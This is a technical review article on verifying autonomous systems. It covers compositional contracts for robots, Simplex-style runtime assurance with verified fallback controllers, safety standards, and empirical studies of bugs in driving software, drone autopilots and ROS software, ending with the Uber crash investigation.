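Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, did join the parts, for a simulated rover that inspects 12 places in a nuclear waste store. They reduced its ROS programs to four components and wrote each one's contract in first-order logic. Further rules allow a component to have several inputs or outputs. The team then checked the components separately:

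| Component | Contract, roughly | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Outputs exactly one position | Code review |
| Navigation | Reports arrival when the rover is at its target | 47 simulated drives |
| Agent | Inspects each place, then goes to the next, or to the exit if radiation is dangerous | Model checking |
| Radiation sensor | Sorts readings into green, orange and red | Proof by hand |

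The model checking exposed a loophole in a property the team had derived from the agent's contract. The property required an "inspect" action after the rover reached each place, but the action doesn't name the place, so a rover that skipped the fourth place and inspected the fifth would have satisfied the property. The team added a stricter version that uses the agent's record of inspected places.

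The localisation contract requires a single position but doesn't require it to be correct, so a rover that always misjudged its position could satisfy every contract. Under the English requirements, the rover returns home only if radiation is too high, which they equate with red, but under the corresponding contract it also returns home for orange.

The navigation tests are also less conclusive than they first appear. The rover stopped 21.4 cm from its target on average, which the team accepted because it had set a tolerance of 25 cm, but the worst run ended 43 cm away. The paper reports a standard deviation of 4 mm, which is impossible for 47 runs that range from 8 to 43 cm with that average. The standard deviation must be at least 3.7 cm, so "4 mm" may be a mistake for 4 cm.

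Luckcuck and colleagues say that the link between the contracts and the checks is not formal, since a person reads each contract and decides what to test or prove. To catch violations that these checks miss, their software turns the guarantees into runtime monitors, which barely slowed the rover. It doesn't yet monitor the assumptions, which an unexpected environment would violate.

### Grasping space debris

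In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) had real hardware to test. Their robotic arm is meant to grab a spent rocket motor by its nozzle and pull it in. A camera produces a cloud of 3D points, one program filters it, another picks the best grasp, and a controller moves the arm.

The software was almost finished when verification began. The team first modelled the architecture in AADL, a language for describing hardware and software components. This led them to separate filtering and grasp selection, which had been a single program. They then wrote 20 requirements in FRET.

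Dafny proofs covered five of the requirements. They established that filtering never produces an empty cloud, that the selected grasp is one of the candidates and has the best angle score, and that the program reports when it finds no grasp. The proofs apply to a Dafny model that the team translated from the Python code, with simplified library functions. If a filter would remove every point, the model returns the unfiltered cloud instead. This satisfies the requirement, but the program must then look for a grasp among points it should have discarded. Another requirement is for "several candidate grasping points", but its formal version only requires the number of candidates to be at least zero, which is always true.

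Monitors checked the logs after each run against eight requirements, one of which Dafny had also covered. All passed in simulation, but two failed on the physical testbed. The arm was supposed to pull the target between 0.3 and 0.5 m, but its safety mode stopped it sooner. The gripper was supposed to apply its maximum force of 180 N, which it could not always reach. The team changed the requirements to 0.2–0.5 m and 100–180 N, based on experiments and similar cases.

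Changing a requirement to match the hardware is reasonable if the new values are still enough for the job. There is some evidence that they are, since the arm completed the grasp on the testbed. When the researchers deliberately reduced the grip to 40 N, the target slipped out and the monitors reported violations. (The paper's text gives the pulling distance in centimetres and its table in metres. A units error like this could easily get into a contract too.)

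The most doubtful assumption is that the target is motionless before contact. The team neither proved nor monitored this, because nothing in the simulation or on the testbed moved the target. They acknowledge that a real mission would need a way to check it. A dead rocket stage may be tumbling, in which case the spacecraft would have to match its rotation before any of the other results applied.

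### One argument from different kinds of evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It starts with a claim such as "the shuttle is safe on this route" and divides that claim into smaller ones until each has its own evidence. The developers of the underwater pipe-inspection vehicle drew theirs in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of diagramming such arguments.

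Evidence from proofs, tests and monitors is hard to combine because each supports a different kind of claim. A proof covers every run of a model, a test gives a failure rate, and a monitor detects some violations after they begin. The top-level claim is often a rate, such as Leahy and colleagues' example of less than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways.

Engineers can put much of this into one sum. The shuttle can hit a stationary pedestrian only if at least one contract fails, so

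chance of a collision ≤ chance that the detector fails + chance that a task overruns + chance that the road is too slippery

The timing and braking proofs don't appear as separate terms, because they have no chance of failing while their assumptions hold. The remaining risk is that an assumption is false, and engineers have to estimate that chance from data. If ten of these estimates each have 95% confidence, the confidence that all ten are right may be as low as 50%. To have 95% confidence in the total, engineers may need 99.5% confidence in each estimate, which takes about 77% more failure-free tests than 95% does.

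Simpler confidence scores can mislead. *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues, 2019) lists four components of a rover and three kinds of method (testing, simulation and formal methods). Nine of the 12 combinations of component and method apply, so the paper gives the whole system a confidence of 75%, which it presents as a first attempt. Adding a fifth component with all three methods would raise the score to 80%, although the vision system would still have only ordinary testing.

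According to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), developers commonly just cite existing verification results in their assurance arguments. If someone then changes the software, the citation remains although the proof no longer applies. Some tools link the argument to its evidence more closely. AdvoCATE, for example, can run a code analyser and put the resulting certificates into the argument. *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (2019) goes further by writing the argument in a theorem prover, which can check its structure and formal parts but not whether, say, 47 simulated drives were enough.

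### What the standards ask for

Standards for road vehicles increasingly require an argument of this kind but mostly leave the choice of evidence to the developer. ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, deals with malfunctions. It recommends but does not require formal verification for software at its two highest integrity levels. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a detector works as designed but misses a person in an unusual costume. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems as a whole. The American standard UL 4600 is built around a safety case, and so is the draft global regulation on automated driving that a UN working party approved in January 2026.

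Aviation is stricter about software. Under DO-178C, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and back. A supplement, DO-333, lets them use formal proofs in place of some tests. Neural networks don't fit this scheme well, because no requirement corresponds to any single parameter. In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency instead asks developers to define an operational design domain for the learned component and show that their data cover it. In November 2025, the agency proposed more detailed rules for trustworthy AI.

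Under ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024), an AI component that uses machine learning in a car needs safety requirements, controls on its data and an assurance argument. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks with formal methods, but this assessment does not define what the networks should recognise.

Fisher argues that certification often assumes a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that won't change during the system's life. ISO 21448 partly addresses this criticism. It assumes that some hazardous scenarios will still be unknown when a vehicle goes on sale, and calls for the manufacturer to keep looking for them while the vehicle is in use.

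## Runtime monitors and verified fallback controllers

A manufacturer that is still looking for hazards after its vehicles go on sale needs onboard protection against those it hasn't found, and runtime assurance is one way to provide it. Engineers leave the complex component unverified and instead verify two smaller programs, a monitor that detects approaching danger and a simple controller that takes over in time. If both programs work and the proofs' assumptions hold, the complex component can make almost any mistake without causing an accident.

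### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which Lui Sha pioneered. Its original purpose, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical machines and update control software while it was running. It has three parts:

| Part | On the shuttle | What engineers must prove |
|---|---|---|
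| Advanced controller | Learned driving software | Only that it cannot block or overwrite the other two parts |
| Safe controller | Full braking | From any state in the recovery set, it keeps the shuttle safe and inside the set |
| Decision rule | A check on speed and free distance | It hands over control before the shuttle can leave the recovery set |

The recovery set contains the states from which the safe controller can still prevent an accident. The safety proof is an induction over control cycles, like the earlier one for the shuttle. In each cycle, either the rule has checked that the advanced controller's command will keep the shuttle inside the set, or the safe controller is in charge. (ModelPlex derives a check of this kind from a hybrid proof.)

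For a stationary pedestrian, the shuttle's recovery set at 8 m/s includes every distance of 12 m or more. If the rule runs ten times a second, the shuttle covers 0.8 m between checks, so the rule must trigger braking at the first check where free space is less than 12.8 m. With a 12 m threshold, the shuttle might already be too close to stop when the rule triggers braking.

If the distance readings are 0.2 s old, the pedestrian is 1.6 m closer than the monitor's data indicate. The rule may then trigger braking at a reading of 12 m when the true distance is 10.4 m, and the shuttle will hit the pedestrian at 3.6 m/s even though the monitor's code meets its specification. Engineers can add 1.6 m to the threshold if they know that readings are never more than 0.2 s old, but no margin helps if the sensor doesn't register the pedestrian.

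The size of the recovery set determines how much freedom the advanced controller has. If engineers can prove only that the brakes deliver 2 m/s², the set starts at 20 m and the rule intervenes 8 m earlier, even when the brakes could deliver 4 m/s². In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge the set for a mobile robot by giving the robot several safe controllers and choosing between them according to the situation. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when a learned controller was driving.

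### Simplex with neural controllers

In the traditional design, the safe controller stays in charge permanently once it has taken over, which is inconvenient if a neural network makes only one bad choice in an hour. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a rule for returning control to the network, and retrained the network during operation to make it less likely to repeat the mistake. They applied this to a rover crossing an obstacle field and to an artificial pancreas.

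Designing the switching rule is often the hardest part. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives the rule automatically from a barrier certificate for the safe controller. In tests on a simulated electricity microgrid, the rule switched control away from a neural network only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable. It also kept the microgrid safe when attackers manipulated the network's inputs.

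Switching is harder when a machine must stay within many limits at once. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) replaces switching with a filter that looks for the safe command closest to the learned controller's output. In a 2,000-second simulation, the filter enforced every constraint on the spacecraft's position and orientation while a conventional controller was set up to push against them.

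### Tests on aircraft

Collins Aerospace applied runtime assurance to a neural network that, like TaxiNet, estimates an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centreline. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains that the team deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images, then used it to steer at 4 p.m.

Three conventional programs estimated the same distance from GPS velocity, from edges in the camera image and from inertial sensors. A selector used whichever estimate was most reliable at the time, and another program predicted how far the aircraft would stray and commanded it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated the selector and the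 speed logic from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. The monitors intervened as intended in these runs, which Cofer presents as demonstrations without giving failure rates.

In a later Collins project on collision avoidance, a neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a way around an intruder aircraft, and a selector predicted both aircraft's paths before choosing a plan. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists a demonstration with an intentionally defective network, again without numerical results. Using the verifier Marabou, the team also found a real defect in a Boeing collision-avoidance network, which failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum permitted distance.

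The most detailed flight results come from Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. Their system, Guardrails, supervised the pilot of a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. Its fallback is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. Instead of storing a recovery set, the software repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest safety margin h along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the fallback's:

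command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × fallback,  where λ = e^(−βh)

When h is zero or more, the constant β determines how early the fallback takes effect. If β is 1, a margin of 3 leaves the pilot with 95% of the control, a margin of 0.5 leaves 39%, and a margin of zero leaves none. The transition is gradual, so the pilot doesn't feel a sudden change of command.

The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, including a floor at 18,700 ft and a ceiling at 22,700 ft. The team reports success on all 14 test points. In one test, however, the measured g-force exceeded its limits by a fraction of a g. This error points to a gap in the team's model, in which the g-force lags behind the command and can never overshoot it. The model also treats the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind.

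The proof covers any source of reasonably smooth commands, so it would also apply to an AI pilot, but a human piloted these flights.

### A lidar check behind a learned detector

These controllers all need information about where hazards are. On a road vehicle, it usually comes from a learned detector, the component that engineers are least able to verify. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a second detector, which uses lidar and simple geometry. It checks successive laser points from the road upwards and treats a point as part of an obstacle if the slope between points changes by more than 10 degrees. The vehicle brakes when this detector finds an obstacle that the learned detector has missed and that the vehicle could hit.

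Like the shuttle's rule about lidar points, this detector doesn't classify objects, which makes a proof possible. Bansal and colleagues derived the minimum height an obstacle must have, at each distance, for the method to be certain of finding it. If the detector is sure to find obstacles within a distance D, the vehicle can brake at rate a and the worst-case delay is L, then the highest safe speed is

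v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For a simulated car and obstacles at least 0.75 m tall, the speed limit was 17.71 m/s, which implies that the range D was about 21 m. With the same range, the shuttle's brakes (4 m/s²) and half-second delay would lower the limit to 11.1 m/s.

The 17.71 m/s limit is based on a worst-case delay of 10 ms, but the paper's timing table lists worst cases of 38 ms for the lidar detector and 10 ms for the check that follows. Using their sum, 48 ms, lowers the limit to 17.4 m/s. Neither limit accounts for time spent waiting for data. If the lidar took 100 ms per scan, the limit would fall to about 16.7 m/s. The method is sound, but its guarantee holds only if the delay used in the calculation is at least as long as the actual worst case.

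The team then tested the detector on real lidar recordings from Waymo, the self-driving car company. In 16 clear-weather scenes, 7,565 of the labelled obstacles were on a possible collision course. The detector's output was automatically matched to 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found those too, but 153 had inaccurate labels and the detector had split the other ten into several pieces. If these were independent tests, no misses would imply a miss rate below about one in 2,500 with 95% confidence. However, many were the same vehicles in successive frames, so the evidence is weaker.

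In 2,400 further simulations, a car approached a stationary vehicle. Below the speed limit, the car with a blinded learned detector did as well as one that braked from the first moment, but above the limit it had more collisions.

The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles and those moving away, so it excludes a pedestrian who steps out in front of the shuttle. It also depends on the weather. Bansal and colleagues estimate, as a rule of thumb, that haze reduces lidar range by a factor of ten and dense fog by a factor of a hundred. A lidar range of 75 m would then fall to 7.5 m in haze, limiting the shuttle to 6 m/s, and to 0.75 m in dense fog, limiting it to 1.2 m/s.

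### Lost performance

A vehicle that brakes for every obstacle near its path is safe but may not reach its destination. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) placed an obstacle in the lane next to a simulated car's and made the learned detector miss it. The car completed all ten runs without a safety check but only one with Perception Simplex. The lidar check in Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it kept stopping the car for an obstacle the car would have passed.

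Their new version lets the check use lane markings detected by the learned software. If the obstacle is in the next lane, the car eases off the throttle instead of braking. It completed seven of the ten runs, again without a collision. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time with the learned software alone and stopped every time with either safety design.

Safety engineers normally forbid a monitor from relying on unverified software. Bansal and colleagues argue that a monitor may use unverified output, such as lane detection, if that output is independent of the function being monitored. Under their fault model, a missed obstacle alone still cannot cause a collision, but if lane detection also fails, the risk is higher than with Perception Simplex, whose monitor does not use lane detection. Suppose a lane fault alone causes an accident 20% of the time, an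 uncaught missed obstacle does so 50% of the time, and a lane fault misleads the monitor that relies on lane detection 50% of the time. When both faults occur, the chance of an accident is 20% with Perception Simplex, 40% with the monitor that uses lane detection, and 60% with no monitor.

The monitor's independence from the obstacle detector is also debatable in the paper's experiment. According to the paper's analysis, the monitor must not use anything that the obstacle detector depends on. But a single end-to-end network produces both the lanes and the obstacles from the same sensor data, so a fault in its shared layers could affect both.

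### False alarms

Even an accurate monitor can have a problem with false alarms because it runs so often. A shuttle whose monitor runs ten times a second for ten hours makes 360,000 checks a day. One false alarm per 100,000 checks would mean three or four needless emergency stops a day, each of which could injure a standing passenger.

*RESCUE* (2026) measured whether acting on alarms is worthwhile for robots controlled by vision-language-action models. One monitor for a version of OpenVLA caught 88% of failures. Stopping the robot at each alarm would have saved robot time overall only if fewer than 1.01% of successful attempts triggered a false alarm. The researchers had tuned the monitor for a 5% false-alarm rate, and on new trials the rate was 7.25%, so acting on its alarms wasted more robot time than it saved. Because the calculation counts only robot time, a monitor that prevents injuries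 could be worth using even with many more false alarms.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) limits the chance of any false alarm over a whole run, instead of at each check. If α is that limit and the run has K steps, the chance of a false alarm by step t is at most α × a^−(K−t), for a chosen constant a. With α = 5% and the paper's default settings, which include K = 400, the chance is at most 0.7% by step 200. However, the monitor needs stronger evidence early in a run, so it takes longer to react to a real fault then.

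An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. *Dual Stress* (2026) reran 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment of the alarm, which prevented 82 of them. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't yet tried braking at other times, so they can't say how much of the benefit comes from the monitor's timing.

### Generating monitors from specifications

Engineers can write monitors by hand, but generating them from formal specifications avoids some mistakes. Suppose the specification is "after a stop request, the shuttle comes to rest within 2.5 s". At ten checks a second, the generated monitor needs only a counter:

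```
count = 0                     if the shuttle is at rest or no stop is requested
        previous count + 1    otherwise
alarm   when count > 25
```

Copilot, a monitoring language that NASA uses, turns definitions like this into C code that uses a fixed amount of memory, which makes the code suitable for flight computers. Without the time limit, the specification would require only that the shuttle "eventually" stop, and a monitor could never report a violation because the shuttle might still stop later.

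ROSMonitoring, which supplied the monitors for the space-debris arm, can place a monitor between two ROS programs to check each message and block those that violate the specification. Farrell and colleagues describe another use, in a simulated warehouse, where a monitor checked the distance between a human worker and a robot hanging from an overhead gantry. The distance limits were based on standards for collaborative robots.

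With GenoM, engineers can add monitors to the formal model that the robot executes. Dal Zilio and colleagues give two examples, preventing a collision and triggering an emergency landing. Because the monitor is part of the model, engineers can also use model checking to find out how long the monitor takes to react.

### Deciding what to do next

None of these tools can work out the right response to a violation. In an example from Leahy and colleagues, a monitor detects that a vehicle is braking less strongly than it should. The vehicle could brake earlier from then on, avoid hazardous conditions or stop driving altogether. Someone has to choose among these responses in advance and verify the choice, which Leahy and colleagues describe as non-trivial.

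Perception Simplex has a similar difficulty, because its guarantee covers obstacles that the learned software doesn't detect, but not bad decisions about those it does. If the learned detector misses a deer in front of the car, the safety layer brakes. As soon as the detector registers the deer, the safety layer gives control back, even if the car then hits the animal. The designers chose this because hitting a deer can be better than swerving into another car, and the lidar check can't determine which is worse.

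A response can also be safe for the next few seconds but leave the vehicle unable to complete its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing filters mostly check for collisions and similar local dangers. It proposes also checking whether the vehicle could still reach its remaining checkpoints after a command, within its budget and without entering restricted areas.

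### Whether other models become unnecessary

If the fallback can catch any mistake, engineers largely don't need a model of the advanced controller, though they may still need models of other components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the arrangement as separating the learned controller's capability from its authority to act. The fallback doesn't have to drive well, so it can be much simpler.

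The proof still needs models of everything the monitor and fallback depend on. For the shuttle, that includes the lidar, software delays, the brakes, the road's grip and how pedestrians move. Engineers don't have to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image, which saves a lot of work, but they still have to show that the lidar returns enough points from a person in the rain.

Some machines also lack a good fallback. A shuttle on a quiet street can usually stop, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop at all. The F-16's turn, at 150 m/s with a 60-degree bank, has a radius of 1.3 km and takes about 28 seconds, so it won't work in a narrow valley. Developers can plan ahead, for example by keeping a route to the hard shoulder or a landing site within reach at all times. The recovery set then includes only states where such a place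 is available, and checking this requires an up-to-date map and a prediction of the surrounding traffic.

Independent failure is harder to establish. Suppose the learned detector misses one pedestrian in 100 and the lidar check misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both fail once in 100,000 encounters. But if one encounter in 2,000 happens in fog thick enough to blind both, they fail together at least 50 times as often. Software bugs can also be shared, so running two identical copies of a program gives no protection against a bug in it. *GURU* (2026) notes that, in experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, such shared software faults are the dominant common-cause concern and diverse designs are the established defence.

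The Collins taxiing system followed that advice by using GPS, vision and inertial sensors. But its vision monitor uses camera images, as the neural network does, and its inertial monitor starts from the best GPS or vision estimate, so an error in that estimate carries over. NASA has flight-tested drones whose runtime assurance runs independently of the unassured autopilot (Ancel, 2024). That independence protects against faults in the autopilot's software but not against bad data that both receive.

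Cofer also asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. The lidar check suggests they can if the vehicle is slow and only has to avoid solid objects. But a monitor that had to predict people's movements would probably need its own neural network.

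## Where formal methods have been applied, and where systems fail

Engineers who can't verify every component need to know which ones fail, and whether existing methods could catch those failures. Literature surveys show where researchers have applied formal methods. Bug trackers, experiments, test reports and crash investigations show where systems fail, but the components differ from source to source.

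### What the surveys counted

The 2019 survey by Luckcuck and colleagues, the usual baseline, covers work from 2007 to 2018 and has a core set of 63 papers. In 33 of them, researchers modelled the robot as a state-transition system, and in 27 they wrote its properties in temporal logic. Of the 49 tool uses the survey lists, 32 involve a model checker and three a theorem prover.

Azaiez and colleagues extended the period to 2024 and searched more widely. They looked in IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and Google Scholar for papers that combined a formal-methods term with a word for autonomy and a type of machine, and found 20,764 results. After removing duplicates, they kept the 428 papers that had all three kinds of term in the title, abstract or keywords. They read those and kept 181.

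Model checking appears in 130 of the 181 papers, runtime verification in 24 and theorem proving in 18. Seventeen papers generate plans from a specification and 15 generate controllers this way, so that the result is correct by construction. A paper can count under several methods. The system model is a state-transition system in 117 papers and differential equations in only 12. Learned components appear in 31 papers, at most six of which are from 2024.

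The figure of 12 probably understates the work on control. The search terms included "model checking" and "theorem proving" but not "reachability analysis" or "barrier certificate", so a control paper counted only if it also used one of the listed terms. Azaiez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare the methods they searched for by name with those they didn't. They also didn't search Scopus or Springer Link, and Springer publishes the proceedings of many formal-methods conferences. Much of the research on verifying neural networks was out of scope because it involves no robot.

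Even a complete count of papers would not measure quality or industrial use. A toy example and the SAMS braking-zone proof, which certifiers accepted, each count as one paper. At least four entries in the 2019 survey are about the same rover, DALA. Companies that verify their own braking software may never publish the work. Both surveys sort papers mainly by method and formalism, so they give only indirect evidence of how much attention each component has received.

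### Bugs in driving software

*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of driving software. It classifies 1,331 bug fixes made by November 2023 in Autoware and Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Improvements to path planning were the most common kind of fix, at 22.9%. Corrections to how data passes through the program made up 13.6%, and concurrency fixes only 0.3%.

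The researchers also recorded which algorithm each bug affected, where they could identify one. Of these bugs, 38% affected planning and navigation, 6% mapping and localisation, 5% perception, 5% control, and 2% prediction. The groups in the published table add up to only about 65%, so the true shares could be higher.

Few of these planning bugs were in a symbolic planner that has a ready-made formal model. About half of the bugs in the planning modules were in the behaviour path planner, which handles manoeuvres such as changing lanes or steering around an obstacle. Another 18.5% were in the planner that sets speeds. This code is mostly geometric, with many special cases, and a plan validator can't check it.

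Some of the bugs would be easy to find in a formal model. In one, the program was supposed to discard signal data from perception once it was too old, but it discarded data from an external source instead. A model checker could find this bug by checking the property "the program never uses perception data older than the limit", but someone would first have to write the property and model the code.

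Bug counts partly reflect where developers are working. Path planning accounts for 27.3% of fixes in Autoware but 9.2% in Apollo. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference partly to Autoware's larger planning module and its many outside contributors. They included only fixes that changed a single file, which excludes many faults involving several modules.

Some of the same researchers had earlier classified 499 bugs from the two projects, up to mid-2019. Planning accounted for 27% of the bugs, perception for 17%, localisation for 11% and control for less than 1%. Of the 140 bugs that directly affected driving, 90 were in planning. Incorrect configuration caused more than a quarter of the 499, but most of those bugs only stopped the software from building. The reports for only five bugs explicitly mentioned safety or security, so the counts are weak evidence of how dangerous the bugs were.

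The two studies classified bugs differently, so perception's lower share in the later study doesn't show that it became more reliable. Faults in learned components are also less likely to appear as bug fixes in the code, since developers often correct them by retraining. In October 2020, for example, users complained that OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, cut across the inner lane line on long bends at night. The developers traced this to their training data. Their localisation software had tracked the edges of light cast by the car's own headlights. Because these edges moved with the car, the software miscalculated the car's motion and mislabelled the recordings. Even a perfect analysis of the trained network could have missed this cause.

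OpenPilot also shows how much the distribution of bugs depends on the system. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) cites a study of 235 OpenPilot bugs, which found 31% in the interface to the car and 26% in planning and control. OpenPilot has to work with cars from many manufacturers, which may explain the large share of interface bugs.

The module that seems to be at fault may also be the wrong one to blame. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes an Apollo car that stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle despite having room to overtake. The planner responded sensibly to a prediction that the other vehicle would move into the car's path. The fault was in a filter inside the prediction module, which has over 29,000 lines of code. A proof about the planner would not have revealed this fault, but a monitor could have compared each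 prediction with what the other vehicle did next.

Tracing faults like this is hard because each module may run thousands of times in one test, and its outputs affect what the sensors detect later. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have paid much less attention to locating and repairing such faults than to testing for them.

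### Bugs in drones and ROS robots

In drone autopilots, the code that handles hardware and sensors has a larger share of the bugs. Taylor, Boubin and colleagues, in *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, examined 277 bugs from 2016 to 2020 in ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used open-source autopilots. They could place 248 of them in a single subsystem:

| Subsystem | Bugs | Could cause a crash or loss of control |
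|---|---|---|
| Hardware interface | 71 | 23 |
| Navigation | 66 | 13 |
| State estimation (position, orientation) | 47 | 11 |
| Communication | 35 | 2 |
| Actuation | 29 | 6 |

Of the 277 bugs, 59 (21%) could cause a crash or loss of control. Mishandled sensor data accounts for 23 of these, and Taylor and colleagues call it the leading cause, but their own table lists about as many ordinary logic errors (24). However, about 37% of all sensor bugs could cause a crash or loss of control, compared with 13% of all logic errors.

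In one ArduPilot bug, a failed GPS receiver reported a speed of zero. The navigation code treated this as a stall and ran its crash routine, which disarmed the aircraft in flight. The developers fixed the bug by making the code check that the GPS was working before using its speed.

One PX4 bug occurred only when two failures happened in sequence. The drone first lost GPS and began its emergency procedure for GPS loss. Its battery then became critically low, so the software tried to return to base or land, but couldn't do either without a position. It switched to a holding mode instead, which cancelled the first emergency procedure, and the drone stayed in the air until it ran out of power.

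Model checking is well suited to finding both bugs. A model of the emergency logic in which any sensor can fail at any time would need only a few steps to reach either crash, and the property "a critical battery always leads to a landing" is easy to write. But PX4 and ArduPilot are conventional code, so someone would have to build the model and keep it up to date.

Other methods would have found fewer of the 277 bugs. Only three involved concurrency, partly because both autopilots use threads in simple ways. About 6.5% involved incorrect units or orientations, which unit-aware types could catch.

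Most of the interaction bugs sampled in one study of ROS software were between programs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, searched 1,402 closed bugs in ten projects, confirmed 364 as interaction bugs and studied a random sample of 121. Of these, 83 were between ROS programs, 18 involved hardware and 20 involved the environment. The study excludes bugs inside a single component, so these figures don't show how common interaction bugs are overall.

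The sample gives a rough idea of which bugs different tools could find. Poor synchronisation, mishandled states and incorrect callback scheduling caused 23 of the bugs (19%), and model checkers are well suited to finding bugs of this kind. In one deadlock, a timer callback waited for another callback that ROS would not run until the first had finished. Another 40 bugs (33%) came from incorrect connections between programs or incorrect messages. For example, one program may publish laser scans under one name while another listens for a different name. A simple program that compares names and message types could catch many of these without exploring the system's states.

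Environmental bugs are harder to catch with proofs. In one, the software left an object's shape out of the scene it used for collision checking, so a robot arm could hit the object while following a plan that had passed the check. A proof about the planner would still have succeeded, because the planner's model did not include the object.

Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues collected 221 bugs from seven ROS systems and rebuilt each faulty version so that other researchers could run it. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) highlights their finding that failures often involve several communicating components even when the repair changes only one file. A study that counts single-file repairs by component will therefore attribute many of these failures to one component.

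### Deliberately injected faults

Bug trackers contain only faults that somebody noticed. Fault injection deliberately introduces a fault, such as a dead sensor or a corrupted number, to find out how the system responds. Taylor and colleagues put five known sensor bugs back into the autopilots and made sensors fail in simulation. They reproduced all five and found that failures of sensors not mentioned in the original reports could also trigger two of them. Losing the compass, for instance, could trigger the PX4 battery bug just as losing GPS did. Developers who read only the reports would underestimate how easily these bugs occur.

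In 2019, Saurabh Jha and colleagues at the University of Illinois and NVIDIA applied fault injection to driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. They used a statistical model to predict which faults would be dangerous and found 561 safety-critical faults in under four hours, while several weeks of random injection had found none. Random faults are often harmless in such software because fresh sensor data replaces a corrupted value a fraction of a second later. A formal model of the control loop can help identify the exceptions, such as a wrong distance value when the car has no safety margin.

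Researchers can also inject faults into a formal model instead of the running software. Luckcuck and colleagues describe work by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, who used this method to calculate what proportion of a robot swarm can fail before the swarm violates its specification. In another study, a robot that had lost only the use of its wheels did more harm than one that failed completely, because it held the whole swarm in place.

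*DriveFuzz* (2022) changes the simulated traffic scenario, rather than the software, to make driving programs collide or break traffic rules. It found 34 bugs, including 18 in Autoware. The misbehaviour came from sensing, perception, planning and actuation. DriveFuzz needed no model of these components because it checked specifications for the whole vehicle, such as "no collisions".

In these experiments, researchers choose which faults to inject or which scenes to generate, so the results don't show how often each component fails in normal use.

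### Disengagement reports

California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, in which the automated system gives up control or the safety driver takes over for safety reasons. According to The Drive, Waymo reported 63 disengagements over 352,545 miles in 2017, or about one every 5,600 miles. In one Waymo case, the car did not detect a sign forbidding right turns on red. Cruise, then a division of General Motors, reported cases in which its cars planned to turn into a lane without enough space, failed to yield, braked too gently for a stop sign or turned too wide.

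The missed sign suggests a perception fault, but the other descriptions fit faults in several components. A car may fail to yield because it didn't detect the other vehicle, mispredicted its path or had a faulty priority rule. Checking a recording against a formal traffic rule could reveal the failure, but not which of these caused it.

Companies write the reports and choose the categories, so one company may label a problem "perception" that another would label "software". The rate also depends on the roads a company uses and how cautious its safety drivers are, so a company could improve its figures by testing on quiet streets. The 2017 numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The reports covered test driving, so they left out more of the companies' driving as those companies moved to commercial service.

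### Crash investigations

Official investigations provide much more detail about each failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe. The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 m away and travelling at 44 mph (about 20 m/s). A car at that speed can stop in about 60 m with a half-second delay and the shuttle's modest 4 m/s² braking.

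The software lost most of this time because it discarded her movement history whenever it reclassified her. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crossing. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but a delay prevented it from braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added the delay to avoid unnecessary emergency stops.

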